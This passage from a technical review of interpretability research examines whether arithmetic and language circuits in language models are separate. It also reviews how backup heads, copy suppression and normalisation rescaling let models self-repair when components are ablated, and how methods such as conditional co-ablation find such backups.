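Subtraction is closely related to addition, so a broader test of specialisation is whether arithmetic and language share circuits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. In the arithmetic tasks, the models had to evaluate expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3. In three of the language tasks, they had to supply a verb that agrees with its subject, a pronoun of the right gender, or a category such as "flower" after "roses, and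 other".

They built each circuit from connections between components. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the score that separates right from wrong answers, and kept the top 2.5%. They then ran each task with only another task's circuit intact, giving all other connections the values they have on a corrupted prompt. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt, and 1 means it matches the full model. The table shows averages over the three language tasks.

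| Model | Arithmetic circuit on arithmetic | Language circuits on arithmetic | Arithmetic circuit on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of circuit are largely separate. The last column supports this better than the one before it. In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic circuit barely helps with language tasks, but the language circuits restore about 40% as much arithmetic performance as the arithmetic circuit does. The language circuits may contain general routes from the prompt to the output that help with almost any task. Testing a random 2.5% of the connections would show how much of this effect is related to language.

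Using the same percentage for every task also distorts the comparison. In Qwen3-8B, keeping the top 2.5% of connections for each task gave a score of 0.98 on writing out an expression in words, but only 0.60 on calculating its value. The writing-out circuit probably included more connections than it needed, while the arithmetic circuit was missing some that it needed. This may be why the writing-out circuit scored 0.48 on arithmetic, although its own task involves no calculation.

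Kisako and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task. The writing-out circuits then restored less performance on other tasks, and the separation between arithmetic and language became clearer. Doubling the fixed size to 5% did not change the broad pattern much.

They also measured overlap directly, as the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Overlap was low for most pairs of tasks, including some where one task's circuit restored much of the performance on the other. Low overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use different mechanisms, because a few shared connections may account for most of the performance on both, and this measure weights all connections equally.

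### What removing an addition circuit does to other tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) at first reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The May 2026 version of their study covers seven models and six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name retrieval and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked all attention heads and MLP layers by estimated effect and, in their main comparison, kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for nearly all of its prompts.

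Li and Subramani found that zeroing the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B lowered addition accuracy by 99 points, and that zeroing another task's circuit lowered it by 99 points on average. Results were similar in the other Llama model and both Qwen models, and they concluded that circuits are not specific to their tasks.

Much of this result comes from the MLP layers. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads but only 28 MLP layers, and the breakdown of its circuits implies that the addition circuit contains at least 22 of the 28. The other tasks' circuits contain about 16 to 21. With only 28 layers in total, any set of 22 must share at least ten with any set of 16, regardless of what the layers do. Removing any of these circuits also disables more than half of the layers in which the model could compute a sum, so it is no surprise that addition fails.

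Li and Subramani acknowledge that circuits with many MLP layers are bound to overlap. Having so many MLP layers in a circuit is also a problem for their random control, which is supposed to remove an equal number from outside the circuit. Only six MLP layers are outside the addition circuit, so the control can't have removed as many as the circuit contains.

Splitting each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task revealed more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit had, on average, about six components that another task's circuit lacked, and at least five of them were MLP layers. Removing these exclusive components lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 on other tasks. Removing the shared core lowered it by about 97 points on addition and about 38 on other tasks. So addition has some specialised components even at this coarse level.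 For the science and multiple-choice questions, removing the exclusive components had a much less selective effect.

The two parts of the addition circuit also appear not to be redundant. Removing one part lowers accuracy by 97 points, removing the other lowers it by 83, and removing the whole circuit lowers it by 99, so the interaction is about 99 − 97 − 83 = −81. Addition needs both parts, although the floor on accuracy also lowers the interaction.

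In a later version of the study, Li and Subramani repeated the tests on individual neurons in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's. The difference averaged 0.7 points for circuits of heads and MLP layers, but 29.4 points for circuits of neurons. With mean ablation, the averages were 1.6 and 36.1 points. The tasks therefore depend on the same MLP layers but largely on different neurons within them.

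All six tasks share 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B, of which 14 are MLP layers and three are attention heads. One of these heads, 15.18, mostly attends to the body of the prompt. On average, it gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in name retrieval. It may have the narrow function of fetching relevant tokens, which is useful in many tasks. A component can therefore have a simple function without being specialised for any task.

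The neurons also vary from one addition to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, only 4% of the neurons in a typical problem's circuit recurred in at least half of the problems. This fits the bag of heuristics account, in which each problem activates its own mix of rules. Li and Subramani then replaced neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe a model's activations using a few active features at a time, and the share for addition rose to 41%. But these features describe the whole residual stream, which also contains information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that they ask for a sum.

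Li and Subramani's results are compatible with those of Kisako and colleagues. Li and Subramani zeroed whole layers, while Kisako and colleagues used a milder intervention, replacing activations with those from another prompt for the same task. Kisako and colleagues also tested connections, and two tasks can use the same layer through different connections.

### Digits, words and code

A neuron specialised for addition might work for only one way of writing the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. For each of three formats (symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code), they ranked late-layer MLP neurons by their effect on the answer, then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three.

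They found the most overlap between formats in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they added lower-ranked ones. They interpret this as a shared core surrounded by format-specific neurons. Measurement noise could produce the same decline, since neurons with small effects are ranked less reliably. Ranking the neurons twice within one format, on different problems, would show how much the overlap declines from noise alone.

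Mean-ablating the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B quickly degraded performance in all three formats, while ablating random sets of the same size had little effect. Performance on addition and subtraction stayed close to the full model's when all late-layer MLP neurons except the shared ones were ablated, with attention and the earlier MLP layers left intact.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong when written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying those of the shared neurons among the top 50 or so per layer corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

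This shows that later layers can use the same neurons' output in different input formats. It doesn't show where the failed run went wrong, because the copied activations may already encode the right answer. The failure could have started earlier, in the transfer of the operands. The two-layer transfer that Mamidanna and colleagues tested worked for symbolic addition but almost never for short stories or Python code. The formats may therefore differ mainly in how the numbers reach the last position, and much less in how the model adds them.

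Writing the numbers themselves as words is a harder test. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's own answer, rather than to the correct one, because the models were often wrong on number words.

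| Format | Median accuracy | Neurons shared with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 13% |

De Varda and colleagues report overlap as the number of neurons two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The last column converts their averages into the share of each circuit's neurons that also belong to the other circuit. By chance, this share would be 1%.

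Models that shared more neurons between digits and English also tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, and the Italian result was not statistically significant. Model size could explain part of this pattern if larger models share more neurons and get more answers right. Thirteen models from six families are too few to separate these influences reliably.

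Comparing individual problems within one model avoids this difficulty. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of the digit circuit's neurons. In English, the total was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. When the circuit contributed very little, the answer was almost always wrong. A large contribution made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee it.

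In Llama-3.1-8B, circuit contribution predicted correct answers in English about as well as the model's own uncertainty did, explaining 11.0% of the variance compared with 11.9% for uncertainty. Uncertainty was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian, but circuit contribution added some information beyond uncertainty in all three languages.

Although only a quarter of the neurons are shared, functional tests suggest that the parts of a circuit two formats share can matter more than their number implies. In Qwen3-8B, Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit for arithmetic in digits scored 0.53 on the same arithmetic in English words, compared with 0.57 for the circuit found for words. Their expressions used smaller numbers and their circuits were made up of connections rather than neurons, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the neuron overlap.

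### Three sizes at most in one family

The three Qwen3 models, which range from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, show no sign that arithmetic and language circuits separate further with scale, as they should if components became more specialised. The language circuits score 0.26, 0.26 and 0.25 on arithmetic, and the arithmetic circuit scores close to zero on language at every size. But the smallest model got fewer than half of the verb and category prompts right, so its language circuits partly reflect wrong answers. In the May version of Li and Subramani's study, about 10 of the 37 components in Qwen3-4B's addition circuit were exclusive to addition on average across comparisons, and about 8 of 37 in Qwen3-8B's.

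Naganna and colleagues' results show a trend. Like Nikankin and colleagues, they sorted neurons by rule. They then checked whether each shared neuron followed the same types of rule in all three formats. The table shows the percentage of shared neurons whose rule types matched exactly.

| Operation | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 36.0 | 44.3 | 53.9 |
| Subtraction | 7.9 | 14.5 | 23.5 |
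| Multiplication | 16.7 | 15.2 | 20.1 |
| Division | 6.0 | 18.5 | 24.8 |

If the trend is real, neurons in larger models keep the same role more consistently across formats, so they are less specialised by format. But the smaller models' labels could also be less consistent because their neurons fit the rules less cleanly. The study also tested each model on a different set of problems, keeping only those that model answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B solved 21% of the symbolic multiplications and Llama-3-8B solved 75%.

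The number of shared neurons for addition also rises with model size, from 332 to 661 to 784. This is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the method selects a fixed number of neurons per layer and the larger models have more layers.

Three unrelated numbers have a one in six chance of being in rising order. The four operations are not independent tests, because they all use the same three models. Differences between families can also be larger than differences between sizes. In Baeumel and colleagues' subtraction tests, replacing the tens neurons worked in 19.5% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 7.5% in Llama 3 70B, but in 53% in Olmo 2 7B, which is close in size to Llama 3 8B.

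De Varda and colleagues' models include four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but their main results don't break down circuit overlap by size. Measuring overlap at each size, on problems that all four models solve in both digits and English, would give a longer comparison across sizes within one family, without the differences in accuracy that complicate the other comparisons.

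## How other components compensate when one is removed

The best-documented case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small, on a non-numerical task called indirect object identification. The model must retrieve a name to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, because John is the one giving. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

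### The circuit and its backup heads

The circuit's 26 heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 move this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to John. Three primary heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to Mary but lower Mary's logit.

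Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three primary heads at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output, found new ones and labelled the eight with the largest effects as backups.

In the intact model, four of the eight heads behave much like the primary heads, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two favour John. This may be why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three "backup" heads whose effect hardly depended on the primary heads.

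### The hand-off in numbers

Gong and colleagues used this circuit to test a method for finding backups. They measured how the direct contributions change when the three primary heads are zeroed. The last component row in the table is the remainder, calculated from their figures.

| Source of direct contribution | Intact model | Primary heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | +2.52 | 0 |
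| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing the primary heads takes away 2.52 logits, but the logit difference falls by only 0.28, so the rest of the network offsets about 89% of the loss. The eight backups supply only about half of this offset (1.11 logits), and the other 133 heads supply 1.17. Each column uses its own run's normalisation, so these increases include any effect of rescaling.

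The same study also compared separate and joint removals.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The last row gives the ratio of 1.9 mentioned earlier. If we treat each group as a single component, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which indicates clear redundancy.

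Even so, about half of the logit difference remains when all 11 heads are removed. With the primary heads gone, the backups contribute 1.68 logits, so removing them too should lower the difference from 2.29 to 0.61 if no other component compensates. It falls only to about 1.27, so components other than the eight documented backups must also be compensating.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the primary heads while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than removing the primary heads alone. The backups therefore help by changing their output, although the loss is only about half of their 1.11-logit rise. Other components probably made up some of the difference, and part of the rise may have been rescaling, which this test does not remove.

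The backups also respond gradually. When researchers scaled down the primary heads' outputs in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. If the backups switched on only after a complete failure, their outputs would not have changed until the last step.

### Heads that attend to the answer instead

Backup heads already attend to the right name in the intact model, but weakly. From the last position, the eight backups give Mary an average of 19% of their attention, compared with 3% for other heads. Head 10.6, for example, gives Mary 29% of its attention but contributes only 0.07 logits. Its contribution rises to 0.21 when the primary heads are removed.

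In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used the model's weights to work out how the primary heads affect where later heads attend. When a primary head copies a name, backup heads attend less to that name. Without the primary head, the backup heads attend more to the name and copy it more strongly.

It is less clear which part of the primary heads' output the backup heads detect. Most backups hardly responded when McDougall and colleagues removed only the part that raises Mary's logit from what later heads received, even though that part would indicate that the answer is already in place. The backups must therefore depend mainly on some other part of the output, which the study did not identify.

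### Heads that have less to suppress

The two heads that lower Mary's logit are useful in ordinary text, though they look harmful on this task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained on a large sample of web text.

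In the name task, the primary heads make Mary the leading prediction, and the name also appears in the prompt, so the same mechanism suppresses it even though it is the right answer. Without the primary heads, Mary is a weaker prediction and the two heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair by later heads to this reduced suppression. If that share also held in the hand-off experiment, it would account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.17 logits gained by the other 133 heads.

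Suppressing heads that weaken towards zero can restore no more than they were subtracting from the answer's logit. Gupta and colleagues found that these heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact GPT-2 XL. Ablating ten retrieval heads reduced this suppression by 0.32 logits, leaving only 0.09 to remove. When the researchers ablated 20 or more retrieval heads, other heads and the MLP layers compensated at least twice as much as the suppressing heads did.

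Heads that suppress the predicted word can also compensate for each other. Removing head 10.7 leaves the predicted word stronger, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. This is also self-repair, although the effect it preserves is the suppression of the correct name.

### Layers that stop erasing a signal

All of these results come from one task. McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in factual recall, using 1,209 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated whole attention or MLP layers and measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's top answer.

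In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the top answer's logit, which the researchers call "erasure", and they lowered it less after the ablation.

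Attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logits when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. Attention contributed more of the repair when the ablated layer was earlier, and MLP layers contributed almost all of it when the ablated layer was layer 23 of 32. These are totals for whole layers, so they can't show whether the same heads or neurons compensate on every prompt.

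### Partial and noisy repair on ordinary text

Both the choice of task and the removal of entire layers could have exaggerated self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore ablated one attention head at a time on general text, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They used models from several families, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of its training data. As before, self-repair is the direct contribution lost minus the fall at the output, but here both are measured on the logit of the correct next token.

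Most heads contribute substantially to only a few predictions, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was highest. In every model they plotted, other components compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads, but on average only partially.

Compensation also varied greatly from token to token. When a single head in Pythia-410M was removed, the rest of the network sometimes offset almost none of the loss and sometimes more than all of it. For head 20.14 in the same model, the direct contribution on a token barely predicted the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda had expected single-head ablations to give cleaner results than removing layers, but the results were not cleaner. A statement such as "the network repairs 70% of the damage" can therefore be accurate on average but a poor prediction for any one prompt.

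### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Pythia-1B also appeared to compensate for the removal of some heads in its last layer. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation can respond to the removal. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length.

Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and everything that remains gets a boost. Rushing and Nanda relate the change in the correct token's logit to the change in the head's direct contribution:

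$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the head's lost contribution because it applies to the whole logit.

The ratio depends on the type of ablation. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, it was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been adding to it.

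Rushing and Nanda estimate the average effect of rescaling at around 30% and warn that this figure is rough. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct contribution and in another as a share of the repair. If the network repairs half of a head's contribution, for example, 30% of the contribution is 60% of the repair.

In name retrieval, rescaling seems to matter less. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors throughout GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of the importance they gain when the primary heads are removed. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that the final normalisation supplied at most 0.21 logits.

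Rescaling can increase a logit difference, but it can almost never turn a wrong answer back into a right one, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from a small fixed offset.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. After they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, the neuron in the final MLP layer that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, they looked at the tokens where head 30.8 contributed most. On over 40% of these tokens, one of the final layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least a tenth of the head's contribution.

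The most helpful neuron was chosen separately for each token, which makes a few neurons look more dominant than they are. An estimated 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed a little, and most of those changes cancelled out. The most helpful neurons also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a fixed list of "backup neurons" would miss most of the compensation.

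### Why a network would have backups

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way does better if it can work without any one part. GPT-2 was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues consider the hypothesis disproved because the Chinchilla model they studied was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

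McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But Pythia also uses separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the output, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so either difference could be responsible. Training the same model with and without dropout would isolate the effect of dropout.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that a network can learn to tolerate damage even when no components are deliberately switched off during training. They suggest that training updates sometimes break a component by accident, which would reward the network for tolerating such failures. They call this "natural dropout" and offer no direct evidence for it.

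In other explanations, repair is a side effect of mechanisms that need not exist for that purpose. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, and copy suppression is useful in an undamaged model. Without the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident in its predictions to slightly underconfident.

Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation for backup heads. On this view, each layer reduces the error remaining in the residual stream's draft of the answer. Several heads can retrieve a name, and the first to do so also removes the signal that a name is needed. If that head is missing, the signal persists and a later head responds to it.

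They tested this by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the primary heads normally receive, and the backups began to copy the name. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text when every head is intact. They are probably normal name-copying heads that are idle on this task. However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that heads that detect repeated sequences do not seem to be repaired.

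Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied seven model families and found that in five of them, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and removing it made the next layer add output in the direction of what was removed, especially early in the network.

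Such a response would offset part of almost any ablation, and it develops during ordinary pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. It can't explain the backups in GPT-2, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models are the two families that lack it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these models may lack it because their designs include dropout. If so, dropout would discourage the response, which is roughly the opposite of the original hypothesis.

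### What is known for numerical tasks

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the documented backup heads all belong to the name-retrieval circuit in GPT-2 small. For number comparison and addition, the closest evidence comes from experiments that remove components separately and together. These experiments can show that something compensated for a loss, but they don't measure each component's direct contribution before and after a removal, as the name-retrieval experiments did.

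On the year task in GPT-2 small, the positive interaction between MLP 1 and MLP 2 is a sign of partial compensation. Both layers come before the circuit that Hanna and colleagues identified, so the result doesn't show whether the circuit's own parts have backups.

The clearest example of compensation during addition is in Llama-3-8B, where Khan and colleagues found that head 15.31 matters more once head 15.3 is suppressed. The output of 15.31 stays the same and only the response of later layers changes, so the mechanism must differ from that of the name-retrieval backups, which change where they attend.

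In other cases, the remaining components did not fully compensate. Removing head 16.21 in the same model, or 28 neurons in MLP 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, eliminated most of the accuracy on addition. By comparison, GPT-2 small kept about 89% of its logit difference without its three primary heads. The Llama models could still have partly compensated, since a network that restores half of a lost signal may still give the wrong answer.

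The mechanisms probably also differ. Copy suppression acts on a predicted token that already appears in the prompt. The prompt "27 + 15 =" does not contain 42, so a suppressing head has no earlier 42 to attend to and cannot compensate by suppressing 42 less. A head that copies names or numbers also cannot replace the MLP neurons that compute a sum.

Copying a final answer from written working is closer to name retrieval, because the number is already in the text. In Liu's experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, no single head was essential, but zeroing five together lowered accuracy. Backup heads may compensate when one head is removed, or the five heads' effects may add together, so that the answer changes only when enough of them are removed. Measuring the other heads' direct contributions before and after the removal would distinguish these explanations.

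In the study of adjacent layers, number tokens such as "202", "26" and "4" in text written by Llama 3.1 8B averaged more than 11 corrections each, while words such as "sustainability" averaged fewer than 8. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a number fragment needs more context, since "202" means something different on its own than at the end of "1,808,202". They counted how often neighbouring layers opposed each other in ordinary text, and did not give the model any comparisons or sums to solve.

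## Finding backup components by removing several at once

Gong and colleagues use a small example to prove the point made earlier, that scores from the intact model can't tell a dormant backup from a useless component. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary component is present and 0 once it is gone, let $b$ be the backup's activation, and let the score for the right answer be

$$q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

While the primary component is present, the score is 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. Once the primary component is removed, the score equals $b$. In the intact model, ablating a component that doesn't appear in the formula would also change nothing, and its gradient would also be zero.

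Real backups are rarely this inactive, but they are still hard to identify from scores computed on the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three primary name-retrieval heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. None of the eight documented backups ranked in the top 20.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace the problem to how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. The researchers built each gate in a toy transformer in which one activation function takes $x$, the sum of two heads' outputs.

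| Gate | Output | Both heads | One head | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Corrupting one input in a good run misses an OR gate, and restoring one input in a bad run misses an AND gate, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's two imaginary circuits. Either test detects an ADDER gate.

When the experimenter removes inputs, three kinds of circuit search each miss at least one input of an OR gate. A greedy search tests connections one at a time and permanently deletes those whose loss makes no difference. It deletes the first input it tests, which makes the second indispensable, so the order of testing determines which input remains. A search that learns a mask over the connections also keeps one input, and which one depends on its starting values. A gradient-based search finds neither.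 When the experimenter restores inputs instead, all three searches find both inputs of the OR gate but miss inputs of an AND gate in the same way.

Chen and colleagues therefore run each search twice, once with corruption and once with restoration, and combine the results. They label a connection AND if only corruption finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested this in GPT-2 small on name retrieval, the year task and pronoun agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves"), with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found by corruption alone, although the two circuits were about equally faithful when run on their own.

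The combined circuits also varied less between runs. The researchers repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the year task, the mask-learning search produced about 98 more disagreements per pair with corruption alone than with both directions. The difference was about 24 for the greedy search and 4 for the gradient-based one. One would expect this if corruption alone picks arbitrary branches of OR gates. But the combined mask is an average of two separately trained masks, and averaging reduces random variation even without OR gates.

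For the name retrieval task, Chen and colleagues compared the gates with the known roles of the heads. OR gates almost always took inputs from heads with the same role, while AND gates combined heads with different roles. They did not do this analysis for the year task, so the study doesn't show which parts of the comparison circuit can replace one another.

The labels also can't measure how much redundancy a model has. Chen and colleagues match the two searches so that each keeps about the same number of connections. If each keeps 1,000 and they share 600, the method labels 400 connections AND and 400 OR in any model. Some of these may be ordinary ADDER inputs that fell just above the cut-off in one search and just below it in the other.

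### Interactions among more than two components

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the same problem without gates. They show that corrupting a component and restoring it have different effects, and that the difference equals the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. This interaction lowers the backup heads' scores when researchers corrupt components in a good run. Ranking heads by the effect of restoring them avoids this, but gives near-zero scores to heads that detect repeated names, because their output matters only when other heads act on it.

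The interaction vanishes when the rest of the network responds linearly, so some benchmarks can't reveal missed backups. Researchers often test circuit searches on small transformers compiled from computer programs, whose true circuits are known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A search could score well on such models and still be unable to find a backup.

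Testing components in pairs isn't always enough either. Suppose any one of three heads, $a$, $b$ and $u$, can supply the answer. Removing one or two of them does no damage, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Only the three-way interaction reveals the redundancy:

$$I_{abu} = d(abu) - d(ab) - d(au) - d(bu) + d(a) + d(b) + d(u) = 1.$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from ablating any set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of these interaction terms.

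Removing more heads can also have a smaller total effect. Replacing the outputs of GPT-2 small's 26 name-retrieval heads with those from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit corrupted, the other 118 heads must have been lowering the logit difference on balance.

### Measuring each candidate twice

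Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, avoids listing all these terms by asking about one chosen set. The analyst supplies a primary set $S$, and the method looks for components that matter more once $S$ is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate each candidate $u$ alone and record the logits, $z_u$.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits, $z_S$.
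4. Ablate the primary set together with each candidate and record the logits, $z_{Su}$.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(z_S - z_{Su}) - E(z_0 - z_u).$$

The function $E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits. It is a variance in which each token $i$ counts in proportion to its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, averaged over prompts:

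$$E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

This uses the whole output distribution, so the analyst doesn't have to specify a right answer. Components whose effects simply add in the logits have zero growth, so they aren't mistaken for redundant ones, as they can be with accuracy scores.

Growth in the size of a head's effect also distinguishes a backup from an opponent that weakens, which a pairwise interaction can't do. In the earlier example, both gave an interaction of +0.3, but the effect grows in size for the backup and shrinks for the opponent. Because size ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, a head that becomes more harmful to the answer would also rank highly.

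The change in a candidate's effect has an exact expansion:

$$(z_S - z_{Su}) - (z_0 - z_u) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

The sum runs over every non-empty subset $R$ of the primary set, so it includes interactions of all orders between primary heads and the candidate. With three primary heads there are seven terms, each involving the candidate: three pairs, three triples and one group of all four heads. The method measures only the total of these terms, which may partly cancel.

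The method needs $2n + 2$ evaluations of the prompt set for $n$ candidates, and no gradients. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, scoring every head took 5.7 seconds in GPT-2 small and 360 seconds in Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring only the pairwise terms in GPT-2 small takes about twice as many evaluations, because each candidate must be paired with each primary head.

### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on name retrieval in GPT-2 small with 96 prompts. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

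| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the primary heads removed | 0.758 |
| Growth, pairwise terms only | 0.927 |
| Growth, all terms | 0.941 |
| Growth in the gradient-based score | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal. Measuring effects only after the removal is much less accurate, because heads that were already important before it still rank highly. With this comparison, gradients work nearly as well as ablations, and the higher-order interactions add little in this circuit.

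Despite the high AUC, many heads near the top of the ranking are false positives. Only four of the eight documented backups rank in the top eight, and about six rank in the top 20. Ranking heads by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference puts all eight in the top 20, with an AUC of 0.984, but the ratio becomes unstable when a head has almost no effect in the intact model.

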